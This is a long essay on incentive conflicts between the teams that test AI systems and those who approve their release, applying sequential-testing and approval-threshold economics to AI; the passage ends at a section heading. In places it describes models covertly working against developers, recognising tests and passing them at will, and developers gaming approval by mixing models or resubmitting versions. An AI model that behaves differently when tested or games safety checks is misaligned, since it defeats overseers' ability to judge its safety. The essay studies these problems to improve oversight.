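# Incentive conflicts between those who test risky AI systems and those who approve their release

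## Who tests, who approves, and what too much or too little testing means

AI developers usually test a new system several times before releasing it, and the people who run the tests seldom decide on the release. The testers see the results first and know how hard they looked for problems, while the people who decide have launch dates, revenue and competitors to consider. When the two groups stand to lose different amounts from a delay or an accident, testing can stop too early or run too long, even if everyone involved is honest and competent.

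Economists study such situations as principal-agent problems. A principal hands a task to an agent, who knows more about the work and may want something different from it. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) gives the usual definition for public administration, where the principal may be an elected official, a supervisor or the public at large, and has only imperfect control. In AI testing the principal is the approver, the person or body that decides whether a system moves to the next stage or goes out to users. The economist's agent is the testing team, the people who run the tests and see the results first. (In AI writing "agent" more often means a system that carries out tasks by itself, which is a good reason to speak of approvers and testing teams.)

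Part of the approver's problem is hidden effort: the approver cannot see how much work the testing team does, so the team can do less unnoticed. A report of no dangerous behaviour looks much the same after two days of searching as after two months. Economists call this slackening of unseen effort moral hazard. One side may also have private information, meaning results or beliefs that the other cannot check. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) points out that such information gaps can exist before the principal chooses an agent and can persist after the agent has acted. An approver may therefore pick the wrong testers and may not find out afterwards.

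### The stages of testing

Staged testing means testing in steps, with a decision after each. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, recommend steps that gradually increase exposure to possible harm, from simulation to deployment. Early tests are cheap and hurt nobody, but they don't closely resemble real use. Later tests are more realistic because real people are using the system, and those people can get hurt.

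OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages in developing and releasing a model. In the research stage, staff train and test the model in isolated computing environments without live internet access. Employees then use it for practical work (internal deployment) before it is released to customers (external deployment). A safety review precedes each move. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it cannot yet count on the model to behave well. Later it relies more on the model's own behaviour and on controls built into the product, so passing the first review is weak evidence that the model would pass the last.

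Outside evaluators, organisations other than the developer that test a model or check the developer's tests, can get involved at several stages. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (November 2026) describes how OpenAI has divided the work. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions, and checks whether existing safeguards would detect this. METR assesses alignment (whether a model does what its makers intend) and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire analyses models while they are still in training, so outside testing at OpenAI overlaps with the research stage.

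A limited release often follows. It gives a small group of users access to the system, partly to learn about harms. Some papers call this beta testing. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners before its public launch in July 2026, according to Dawn's *OpenAI to unveil GPT-5.6 on Thursday after delaying launch*. A regulatory sandbox is a related rule that allows use of a new technology up to a limited scale. The limit may change as evidence comes in. Engineers also use "sandbox" to mean an isolated computing environment.

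Decisions about an AI system continue after its full release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats deployment as a governed stage with criteria for release, update and retraction. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) describes a cycle of testing and fixing that continues after a product reaches the market. A developer can also decide late not to release a model, as OpenAI did when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Such a decision can cover a whole class of systems, as when Anthropic paused general release of its new advanced models that November (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

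### The chain of delegation

Members of the public cannot test a model, so they leave it to governments to decide what developers may release. Regulators in turn leave most of the testing to the company, which has the model, the staff and the computers. The company's leadership gives the work to a testing team and may also commission an outside evaluator. This adds another layer of delegation, because the evaluator knows how thoroughly it worked and the company does not.

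Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, defend the longest version of this chain. Writing about systems that decide on matters such as loans and job applications, they argue that private as well as public decision-makers are, to varying degrees, agents of the public. Shareholders might reply that a company's directors work for them. These views can both be true, in which case the company's leadership answers to two principals, the public and the shareholders, who may want different amounts of testing.

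The same organization can be the approver at one stage of review and the tester at the next, as happened with GPT-5.6. Inside OpenAI, leadership decides what to do with the results its staff bring. In the government's review, OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer officials' questions, according to an Axios report relayed in Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approves OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout after safety testing*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, ran the government's tests. The department then approved the broad launch, according to a source whom Axios quoted and Dawn cites. The review took place under a voluntary framework, in which developers offer certain models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners.

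Errors in such a chain pass from one stage to the next. If a testing team cuts its search short, leadership may pass the clean result to a regulator in good faith, and the regulator can't easily see that work is missing. An extra checker helps only to the extent that it has better incentives and can see what the others saw.

Someone must also set the approval threshold, which is how strong the evidence must be before the approver says yes. Gipiškis and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, and they regard the judgement that a risk is acceptable as partly moral. They argue that, under the European Union's AI Act, neither the safety engineers nor their managers should make the moral part of that judgement alone, and that it calls for an inquiry into what society finds acceptable. But in February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio,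 Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no established mechanism for validating developers' decisions to accept a risk before release. The American review of GPT-5.6 a few months later is a partial exception, but it was voluntary.

A threshold is of little use if the approver drops it when a launch date gets close. Commitment is the approver's ability to set a rule in advance and keep to it after the results are in. It matters because testers who expect the approver to relax the rule will plan their work accordingly.

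### When a single decision-maker should stop

We can say that a team tested too little only if we have an idea of the right amount. The standard account comes from Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, who published *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) and then a general theory, *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). Earlier statisticians had mostly assumed that an experiment has a single stage. Wald let the experimenter look at the results after each stage and then either make a final decision or run another stage.

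Wald's running example is a batch of manufactured goods that an inspector must accept or reject without knowing what proportion is defective, because checking every item would cost too much. Accepting a batch with a defect rate above some cut-off causes a loss, as does rejecting one with a rate below it, and both losses grow with the distance from the cut-off. Wald judged procedures by their "risk", which he defined as the expected loss from a wrong final decision plus the expected cost of testing. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, characterised the best procedure under very general assumptions and solved the case of two actions with a fixed cost per observation. The same problem arises wherever someone must stop observing and act. In a 2009 essay on knowing when to stop, Hill gives the examples of a software maker who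 must quit debugging and launch, and a governor who must order an evacuation.

Another test of an AI system is justified only if the expected harm it avoids exceeds the cost of the test and the delay. Strictly, the decision-maker should compare stopping now with the best possible plan for further testing, because two more tests may be worthwhile even when one alone is not. If each further test is worth less than the one before, considering only the next test is enough. *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection* (2026) shows that when a choice depends on an unknown average, testing should continue while the current estimate lies between an upper and a lower boundary, and that stopping early requires stronger evidence than stopping late.

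Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. Each round of testing catches a dangerous model half the time and never raises a false alarm, and a model that fails is not released. Releasing a dangerous model does 200 units of harm to society, and each round of testing costs 1 unit, including the delay. The chance that round *n* is the first to catch a danger is 0.1 × 0.5ⁿ, so that round avoids an expected harm of 0.1 × 0.5ⁿ × 200. A company bears only 30 of the 200 units of harm but the full cost of each round. A testing team expects blame for all 200 but bears only 0.1 of each round's cost.

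| Round | Harm avoided for society (a round costs 1) | Harm avoided for the company (a round costs 1) | Harm avoided for the team (a round costs 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.75 | 5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.38 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.19 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 7 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Reading down each column until the figure drops below the cost gives 4 rounds for society, 1 for the company and 7 for the team. The table values every round from the starting point, but a decision-maker who updates after each round gets the same answer. For society, three clean rounds reduce the chance of danger from 10 per cent to about 1.4 per cent, so a fourth avoids 1.37 in expected harm and a fifth would avoid only 0.69.

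The company under-tests, meaning it stops even though another test would be worth more to everyone affected than it costs. It skips three rounds that would have avoided 8.75 of harm at a cost of 3, a net loss to society of 5.75. The team over-tests, meaning it continues even though another test is worth less to everyone affected than it costs. Its three extra rounds avoid about 1.1 of harm at a cost of 3, a net loss of about 1.9.

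Over-testing can be the larger fault when delay does serious harm, for example because patients are waiting for a medical system. If each round of testing does society 8 units of harm, the best number of rounds for society is 1. A team that feels a tenth of that harm would still run 4, wasting a little over 15 units.

The assumption most likely to fail is that each round of testing has an independent chance of catching the danger. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that no set of pre-release tests can anticipate every way a model might fail. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) adds harms that build up over months of use, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, which a fixed set of test questions cannot detect. If a third of dangerous models would pass every round, the best number of rounds falls from 4 to 3, because each round catches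 less, and an expected harm of about 6.7 remains however long the testing goes on. To address that remaining harm, the approver needs a different kind of test, a smaller release, or a reason to think that the benefits are worth the risk.

Nobody can put a firm figure on the harm from a real model, and some stopping rules try to do without one. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, base theirs on the probability that the next session will show a kind of failure not yet seen in testing. The classic estimate divides the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of sessions, so twelve such types in 1,000 sessions suggest a chance of about 1.2 per cent. Statistical guarantees for that estimate assume that the number of sessions was fixed beforehand. A developer who checks after every session and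 stops at the first satisfactory figure will stop too early too often. Li and colleagues construct an upper bound on the probability that remains valid however often the developer checks. Testing ends when the bound falls below a tolerance chosen by the developer, who also chooses how small a chance of error to allow.

This removes one way for people to deceive themselves or others. It doesn't determine what the tolerance should be, and the bound limits how often failures occur regardless of how serious they are. With a tolerance of 0.1 per cent and a million sessions a day, users could encounter failures unknown to the developer in up to a thousand sessions, on average, on the first day. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the failures do and whom they affect.

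### Where the interests part

Wald assumed a single experimenter, for whom the loss from a wrong decision and the cost of testing were given. Conflict begins when the approver and the testing team would assign different values to that loss or cost.

The tester and the approver may bear unequal shares of the harm. Some harm is external, meaning that it falls on people other than the developer and its customers. Bengio and colleagues give the example of fake intimate imagery, which harms its victims but not the maker of the system. The company in the numerical example bears 30 of 200 for this sort of reason. It may also have a liability cap, the most that a person or firm can lose when a released system does harm. Bankruptcy sets such a cap even where the law does not, because a firm cannot pay out more than it has. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) lists differences in insolvency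 risk among the distortions in the AI industry, and says that managers' own incentives probably favour short-term revenue growth over long-term safety. If so, the person who signs off a release may take into account even less than the company's 30.

Delay also hurts some people more than others. A developer that postpones a release for more tests may lose customers to a less careful rival, as Bengio and colleagues note. Suppose a company bears all 200 of the harm but loses 4 with every round of testing because a competitor is close behind. It stops after 2 rounds, when 4 would be best for society. Stricter liability would not be the obvious remedy, since the company already bears the whole harm. The testing team is usually much less affected by lost sales, which is why the team in the example wants 7 rounds. *The Watchtower Imperative* argues that commercial pressure also shapes the tests,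 and that companies design internal evaluations to confirm readiness for launch rather than to find as many failures as they can. The incentives make that plausible, but showing that it happens would take evidence from inside companies.

The last source of conflict is a difference in beliefs about the risk, which can arise even when the approver and the team share every cost equally. With the full harm of 200 and a cost of 1 per round of testing, someone who puts the chance of danger at 2.5 per cent wants 2 rounds, while someone who puts it at 20 per cent wants 5. Sharing the results should narrow the gap if it comes from private information, but the two sides may still disagree after reading the same test report if they started with different assumptions about a technology with a short record.

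An outside observer will have trouble telling these two cases apart. A company that tests once may believe the risk is 10 per cent and bear only 30 of the 200 in harm, or it may bear the full 200 and believe the risk is 1.5 per cent. Its expected loss is 3 either way. The remedy is more liability in the first case and better evidence in the second.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal models deal with this difficulty by assuming values for the shares, costs and beliefs, then working out what each side will do. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), competing laboratories race for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any one of them destroys the stakes of all. Making every laboratory spend 25 per cent of its research on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75.0 to 53.6 per cent, while coordination between the laboratories lowers it to 4.1 per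 cent. The direction of that result and the mechanism behind it are informative, but the percentages depend on the numbers put in, and we cannot learn from any model what share of the harm a real company expects to bear.

Experiments can change one incentive while holding the others fixed, which real companies never do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants played a race game, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. This is decent evidence about how people respond to losing a race, but much weaker evidence about how a company with a board, lawyers and a safety team would respond.

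Records from auditing, drug approval and aircraft certification cover enough decisions by professionals with careers and money at stake that researchers can look for patterns. The records seldom show what caused these patterns, because firms choose their auditors and regulators look hardest at the cases that already worry them. Applying the lessons to AI also requires an argument that, for example, a drug trial is similar enough to the testing of a language model.

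Case reports from AI companies are about the right subject and can reveal motives, deadlines and objections that no dataset contains. But there are few of them, they often rely on unnamed sources, and the people who talk to reporters are not a random sample of those who were present. The reports also rarely show what another round of testing would have found. More broadly, Bengio and colleagues judge that evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice is limited, partly because there is so little incident reporting and monitoring.

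## Models of approval rules when the tester wants a yes

Wald's inspector both paid for the tests and made the decision. Later economists split these jobs between a developer, who pays for the tests and wants approval, and an approver, who controls only the decision. Most had drug companies and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in mind. Their models treat the developer and its testing team as one party, so they leave out any conflict inside the company.

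### When to give up and when to approve

In *Research and the Approval Process*, Henry and Ottaviani (2019) consider a product that is either good or bad. The developer and the approver start with the same estimate of the chance that it is good, and both update it after seeing each test result. The developer pays for testing as long as it continues and earns a fixed amount from approval, whether or not the product is good. The approver gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. Rejection is worth nothing to either side.

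As in Wald's problem, testing continues while the estimate lies between two levels, but here the developer sets the lower level and the approver sets the upper one, called the approval threshold. The developer gives up if the estimate falls to the lower level, where success is too unlikely to justify the cost of testing, and the approver approves if it reaches the threshold. A higher threshold makes the developer give up sooner, because it must pay for more tests to get the same reward.

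If the developer may ask for approval only once and the approver must answer yes or no, the developer tests until the approver is just willing to say yes, then asks. The approver gains nothing on average from such approvals. Henry and Ottaviani see an example of this arrangement in the early twentieth century, when a council of the American Medical Association could decline to endorse a drug but could not ask for more research.

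An approver that can send the developer back for more tests, as the FDA could after 1938, is tempted to do so too often, because the developer pays for them. The developer foresees this and gives up sooner. The approver does better if it can commit to a somewhat lower threshold of evidence than it would otherwise insist on. A small reduction barely hurts the approver, because the last bit of evidence was hardly worth waiting for, and the developer keeps testing products it would otherwise have dropped. Both sides are better off than they would be without the commitment.

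A worked example with 100 products, half of them good, shows the size of these effects. The approver gains 1 from each good product it approves and loses 4 from each bad one, so it is willing to approve a product only if the probability that it is good is at least 80 per cent. The developer gains 1 from each approval. If a product is good, each 0.25 the developer spends on testing typically multiplies the odds that it is good by 2.7. Delay itself costs nothing.

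| Approval threshold | Developer gives up at | Good products approved | Bad products approved | Approver's net gain | Developer's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 40 | 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 90% | 27% | 33 | 3.6 | 18 | 13 |
| 93% | 31% | 28 | 2.1 | 20 | 8 |
| 95% | 35% | 24 | 1.3 | 19 | 5 |
| 98% | 47% | 6 | 0.1 | 6 | 0.2 |

A developer that may apply for approval only once will aim for the 80 per cent row. An approver who can commit to a standard in advance will set it at about 93 per cent. Raising it to 98 per cent would keep out nearly all the bad products, but the developer would then abandon most of the good ones. Without commitment, this approver would keep asking for more evidence because it loses nothing by waiting, and a developer who expected that would never start testing. If the approver does lose something from delay, as Henry and Ottaviani assume, some testing takes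 place even without commitment.

Henry and Ottaviani judge each arrangement by the two sides' combined gain. If testing were free and instant, an approver with commitment would achieve the best possible result. They find that when testing is expensive or slow enough, letting the developer choose when to ask is better, because an approver with more power ignores both the cost of testing and the developer's benefit. The total is already higher in the 80 per cent row (29) than in the 93 per cent row (28).

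That ranking holds only if the two sides' gains and losses include everything that matters. If each bad product also does 1 unit of harm to outsiders, the total falls to 19 in the 80 per cent row but only to 26 in the 93 per cent row. The case for letting developers choose the moment is therefore rather weak for AI systems that could seriously harm outsiders.

In the model so far, the developer always gives up too early and so tests too little. It can test too much when the approver also counts the developer's costs and the product sells at a high price. The developer may then keep testing an unpromising product because approval would be so profitable, and the approver should set a tougher threshold to discourage this. An earlier draft, Henry and Ottaviani's *Research and the Approval Process* (2014), assumes that the developer also loses when a bad product is approved. Under that assumption,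 the two sides together can do more research than either would do alone. It is therefore hard to say whether an AI developer will test too little or too much without knowing how much it would lose from a bad release.

### A threshold that falls after bad news

Henry and Ottaviani's approver commits to one threshold. McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, shows that if the developer is free to quit, the approver can do better by lowering the threshold when the developer is about to do so. In the example above, a developer facing a 93 per cent threshold quits when the estimate drops to 31 per cent, and the approver gets nothing from the abandoned product. If the approver now offers to accept 88 per cent, the developer carries on. Approval at 88 per cent is still worth 0.4 to the approver on average, so lowering the threshold is better for the approver than letting the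 developer quit.

The best rule in McClellan's model keeps the threshold fixed until the evidence is so poor that the developer is about to quit, then lowers it just enough to keep the developer going. The threshold stays there if the results improve and falls again only when the evidence reaches a new low. Eventually, lowering it further would harm the approver more than the extra information would help, so the approver rejects the product. The threshold therefore depends on the worst point reached so far as well as on the current evidence.

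Each concession only makes up for the developer's poorer prospects after a new low, so the developer gains nothing from reaching one. However, the rule leads to a higher error rate among slow approvals than among quick ones, whereas a single decision-maker with a fixed threshold would have the same error rate for both.

McClellan suggests that regulators can lower the threshold in practice by allowing a second trial at the same standard as the first. Suppose a product needs 10 points of favourable evidence, and the first trial ends in failure at minus 5. If the second trial starts from zero and reaches 10, the regulator will approve the product with a total of only 5 points. Drug companies often run further trials after a failed one and win approval if these succeed.

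McClellan finds that when neither side has private information, the same outcome is possible even if the approver cannot commit. This seems to contradict Henry and Ottaviani, who found that commitment made both sides better off. The results probably differ because players in Henry and Ottaviani's model respond only to the current estimate, while McClellan's threshold also depends on what happened earlier, so a developer can react to a broken promise. A binding rule would still help, because a good outcome is possible without commitment but not guaranteed.

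### A fast track for confident developers

Developers often know something about how promising a product is before formal testing begins. A drug company has its laboratory results, and an AI company has watched its model throughout training. The approver would like to ask developers what they know and be less strict with the promising products, but every developer would then claim to be confident.

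McClellan proposes a fast track for developers that report high confidence. A developer on it starts with a low approval threshold, but if the evidence falls to a set failure point, the developer leaves the fast track and the threshold jumps. The developer can continue testing, and the higher threshold gradually falls if the results get worse.

The penalty deters developers with private doubts because they think they are more likely to incur it. Suppose one developer believes its product has a 75 per cent chance of being good, and another believes the chance is 25 per cent. The fast track leads to approval if the evidence multiplies the odds that the product is good by 4, and to removal if it divides them by 4. A good product is then approved 80 per cent of the time and a bad one 20 per cent. The confident developer therefore expects a 35 per cent chance of removal, and the doubtful one expects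 a 65 per cent chance. With the right thresholds, the doubtful developer prefers the ordinary route.

Here the approver must be able to commit to its rules. Once a developer has left the fast track, the new threshold is higher than the approver would now like, so it will want to lower it. If developers expect that, those who doubt their own systems will apply for the fast track too. The approver may also have to promise these developers approval on evidence so thin that it expects a loss, to keep them honest about their doubts. McClellan thinks that the FDA can keep such promises because it reviews many drugs, and companies would remember if it broke its word. A government office that reviews a few advanced AI models a year, under a voluntary framework, has much less of a reputation to protect.

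*Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) models an approver who sorts developers in a single step by offering them a menu. Each option combines an entry cost, a test threshold and a reward for approval, and the developer's choice reveals its private belief.

High testing costs can also help sort developers by how confident they are in their products. McClellan finds that when developers have no private information, high costs always hurt the approver because developers quit sooner. When they do have private information, high costs may help, since a developer that doubts its product is less willing to pay. In *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026), the regulator subsidises testing by committing to pay a share of the developer's costs, and decides after each trial whether to approve the product or ask for another trial. The subsidy should reduce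 early quitting, but it also makes it cheaper to gamble on a product that probably doesn't work.

### When a worthless product is worth testing

Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, imagine a trial that costs $10 million and leads to approval for 80 per cent of effective drugs and 5 per cent of worthless ones. If approval brings in $100 million, a company that knows its drug is worthless can expect only $5 million in revenue, so it doesn't run the trial. If approval brings in $1 billion, the company can expect $50 million in revenue and makes an average profit of $40 million by running the trial. If companies then tested 20 worthless drugs for every effective one, about 56 per cent of approved drugs would be worthless.

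The break-even false-approval rate is the cost of the trial divided by the value of approval. If a trial costs $10 million and approval is worth $1 billion, the break-even rate is 1 per cent. At any higher rate, a developer would profit on average from testing a product it knows to be worthless. At 0.5 per cent, it would lose $5 million on average. If a regulator paid half the cost of the trial, the break-even rate would fall to 0.5 per cent. The economist Aleksey Tetenov proposed in 2016 that approvers set their thresholds on this basis.

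A strict threshold of this kind screens out fewer products than one might hope. Suppose the trial still approves 80 per cent of effective drugs at the 0.5 per cent standard. A developer then breaks even when it believes its drug has a 0.6 per cent chance of working, so the rule deters only developers who are almost certain that their drug does not work. A tougher standard also normally requires a larger trial to approve as many effective drugs, which raises the cost again.

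Bates and colleagues replace the yes-or-no decision with a limit on profit. Before the trial, the developer picks a scoring rule from an approved menu. The score can't be negative and must average no more than 1 for a worthless product. Statisticians call such a score an e-value. The developer may earn up to the cost of the trial multiplied by the score. After a $10 million trial, a score of 50 would permit profits of up to $500 million, and a score of 0.2 only $2 million. *Truthful and Admissible Principal--Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) points out that a lucky result can still bring a large reward for a worthless product, but such a product has at most a 1 per cent chance of scoring 100 or more.

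A developer that knows its product is worthless cannot expect to recover its costs, whichever scoring rule it picks. The approver needs to know the cost of the trial, because a developer that exaggerates it raises its own profit limit, but doesn't need to know how many worthless products are in circulation.

Adusumilli and Vemulapati (2026), in *Designing persuasive experiments*, suspect that the usual 5 per cent standard has spread partly because regulators struggle to learn developers' true costs and preferences. They propose that the approver set a minimum expected benefit to society and let the developer choose any trial design that meets it. A natural minimum is the expected benefit of a conventional trial. In calculations based on past clinical trials, their designs need on average over 48 per cent fewer participants than conventional trials with the same social benefit, and save nearly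 $6 million. Both sides must start from the same beliefs about how well the treatment is likely to work, which is easier to arrange for a drug with many predecessors than for a new kind of AI system.

### Adaptive tests and rules for AI

Developers sometimes look at results before a trial ends. If the score was designed for a trial of fixed length, a developer could inflate it by stopping when the results happen to look good. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, therefore require that a worthless product's score average no more than 1, no matter when the developer chooses to stop. Li and colleagues' bound on unseen failures also guards against this kind of selective stopping.

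The approver can pay the developer at the end or in stages. Suppose the developer pays $10 million to enter, then earns $100 million when its score first reaches 20 and another $500 million when it reaches 100. A worthless product has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching the lower score and a 1 in 100 chance of reaching the higher one. Its developer can therefore expect at most $5 million from each payment, or $10 million in total, which is no more than it paid to enter. An AI regulator might use such a scheme to let a system reach more users as evidence builds up.

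In this model the developer pays once, at the start, and later rounds are free. It never has to decide whether another test is worth the money, so the early quitting on which Henry and Ottaviani's and McClellan's results depend cannot occur. Bates and colleagues have a version with a cost for each round, but it requires the number of rounds to be fixed in advance. An approver of AI systems would probably need to allow for both a cost for each round and an open-ended number of rounds.

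*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to AI services. The regulator in its model can query a system but can't inspect its internal workings. The regulator charges an entry fee and offers licences that limit the price of the service according to the test results. The rule is meant to ensure that every provider that breaks the requirements expects to lose money and every provider that meets them expects a profit.

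They prove that such a rule exists only if mixing non-compliant systems can never produce compliant results and the set of non-compliant results includes its own boundary. Many checklists fail the first condition. Suppose a regulator allows an error rate of up to 5 per cent on each of two tasks. One model makes errors 8 per cent of the time on the first task and never on the second, and another model does the reverse. Both are non-compliant, but a provider that sends each query to one of them at random gets a 4 per cent error rate on each task and passes.

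The regulator could tighten the rule to exclude such mixtures, but it would also turn away an honest provider whose single model makes errors 4 per cent of the time on each task, because the evidence looks the same. This is a practical problem because many AI services already route queries among several models. Whether the mixture is a cheat depends on the harm. Users of the mixed service are as well off as users of the honest one if only the average error rate matters, but the average is the wrong thing to regulate if one of the models is dangerous in some situations.

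### How well the assumptions fit AI

All these approval models need an agreed measure of evidence. A drug regulator can work out how often a worthless drug would pass a trial, because it knows what patients look like without treatment. To score an AI safety test this way, the approver must know how a dangerous AI model would behave in it. Suppose a test costs the developer $10 million, release is worth $1 billion, and the approver expects a dangerous model to pass 0.5 per cent of the time. At that rate, a developer that ignores the danger would lose $5 million on average by submitting such a model. But if the model recognises the test and therefore passes half the time, the developer can expect to make $490 million. A stricter pass mark would not help much if the model can produce clean results at will.

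The models also assume that the product stays the same during testing. This is roughly true of clinical trials, because the company cannot change the molecule partway through. But AI developers test a system largely to find problems, then retrain it to fix them, so the earlier results describe a different system. McClellan's falling threshold makes little sense if retraining fixed the fault that caused the bad results, and it is dangerous if retraining only taught the system to pass the tests.

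If the approver treats every new version as a new product, a developer can also keep resubmitting a dangerous model until one version passes. At a false-approval rate of 0.5 per cent, a developer that submits ten versions has nearly a 5 per cent chance that at least one will pass, if the results are independent. Repeating an automated test may also cost far less than repeating a clinical trial, although delay adds to the cost of each attempt. If each attempt costs $100,000 and release is worth $1 billion, the developer breaks even at a false-approval rate of 1 in 10,000. The approver could reduce the incentive to resubmit by charging for each attempt or by setting one limit on false approvals for the whole family of versions.

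In the models of Henry and Ottaviani and of McClellan, rejection is worth nothing to the tester, but an AI company can use an unreleased system for its own work. Approval is therefore less valuable to the company, and it has less reason to pay for further tests. A dangerous system can also do damage inside the company while the approver is still deciding.

Finally, the approver has to see the results. Henry and Ottaviani's conclusions still hold if the developer sees the results first, provided that it can prove what it found and the approver knows how long the testing lasted. McClellan relies on developers registering their trials in advance and on results that others can verify. An approver who receives only a summary from an AI company may not know how many tests the company ran or which ones it left out. If a worthless safeguard passes a test 5 per cent of the time, a developer that runs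 20 independent tests has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one pass to report.

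## Models of limited release when early use exposes the public

In the approval models of Henry and Ottaviani and of McClellan, the developer pays for every test, and testing does not harm the public. In a limited release, by contrast, the first users pay the developer, so testing brings in money, and any harm reaches the public before anyone knows whether the system is safe. Adding people to the test reveals more about the system but exposes more of the public to possible harm.

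### How many people to expose

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study a developer that has already built a system and can sell it in two periods. In the first period, the developer chooses how many people may use the system. In the second, it either sells to everyone or withdraws the system. Users benefit, but each additional user also slightly harms the whole population, for example by spreading false information. The developer charges users as much as they will pay. It bears no more of the harm than a single household does, and it expects less harm than the rest of society does. Guerreiro and colleagues treat this optimism as honest disagreement about an uncertain risk.

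They compare the developer with a planner, an imaginary decision-maker who counts everyone's gains and losses and shares society's beliefs. Either one releases the system to everyone at once if the benefits it counts exceed the harm it counts. Otherwise it starts with a test group of this size:

min{[αΛN/κ]^(1/(1−α)), 1} × κ

- *N* is the number of households that could use the system.
- κ (kappa) is the smallest test group that is certain to produce information about the harm. The minimum in the formula stops the group there, since more people would add nothing.
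- α (alpha), a number between 0 and 1, determines how much a smaller group reveals. A group of *m* people produces information with probability (*m*/κ)^α, so when α is low a small group is nearly as informative as a large one.
- Λ (lambda) compares what information is worth with what it costs. The top of the ratio is the gain per household that the decision-maker expects from being able to release the system after good results and withdraw it after bad ones. The bottom is the net loss it expects from letting one more person use the system during the test. The ratio rises if the second period matters more than the first.

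Suppose *N* is 1,000,000, κ is 100,000 and α is 0.5. For a planner with a Λ of 0.06, the term in square brackets is 0.5 × 0.06 × 10 = 0.3 and its square is 0.09, so the planner exposes 9,000 people and has a 30 per cent chance of learning something. For a developer with a Λ of 0.12, the term is 0.6 and its square is 0.36, so the developer exposes 36,000 people and has a 60 per cent chance. Doubling Λ therefore doubles the chance of learning something but quadruples the number of people exposed.

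The next table shows each side's net gain, measured in units of the loss that side expects from adding one person to the test. Information is worth 60,000 of these units to society and 120,000 to the developer.

| People in the test | Chance of learning | Society's net gain | Developer's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 16% | 7,000 | 16,500 |
| 9,000 | 30% | 9,000 | 27,000 |
| 20,000 | 45% | 6,800 | 33,700 |
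| 36,000 | 60% | 0 | 36,000 |
| 100,000 | 100% | −40,000 | 20,000 |

With 36,000 people in the test, the harm it causes cancels out everything society could gain from the results, so society would do just as well with no test and no release.

The developer tests on too many people because its Λ is too high. It leaves out nearly all the harm to others, so a test seems nearly harmless and a later release seems profitable. It also considers good results more likely than the planner does. This over-testing is unusual because the excess is in the number of people exposed rather than in time or money spent.

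The same developer often fails to test at all. Suppose the system is worth $100 to each user. The planner starts with a test group if the expected harm to the whole population from one more user exceeds $100. A developer that bears only one household's share of that harm, in a population of a million households, tests only if its own share exceeds $100, which means total harm of about $100 million per additional user. Between these two thresholds, the developer releases the system to everyone untested, while the planner would test it first.

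Taken literally, the model implies that an unregulated developer would hardly ever choose a limited release. Guerreiro and colleagues nevertheless regard Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its AI system Claude Mythos in April 2026, as an example of their kind of testing. A company that limits a release voluntarily probably has motives that the model omits, such as protecting its reputation or avoiding stricter rules.

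Customers restrain the developer somewhat, because they will pay less for a system they expect to harm them. That restraint disappears if they overlook the harm, for example because relying on a chatbot weakens their memory only gradually. The developer can then charge the full $100 and has even less reason to test.

An earlier version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), reported that developers have weaker incentives to test than the planner. This is compatible with the later result, although it sounds like the opposite. In the 2023 model, even the smallest test group revealed the harm with certainty, so there was no reason to enlarge it, and the only choice was between testing and releasing. The developer released in cases where the planner would have tested, as it still does in the 2026 model. The later version adds the size of the group when the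 developer does test.

### Why liability and taxes fall short

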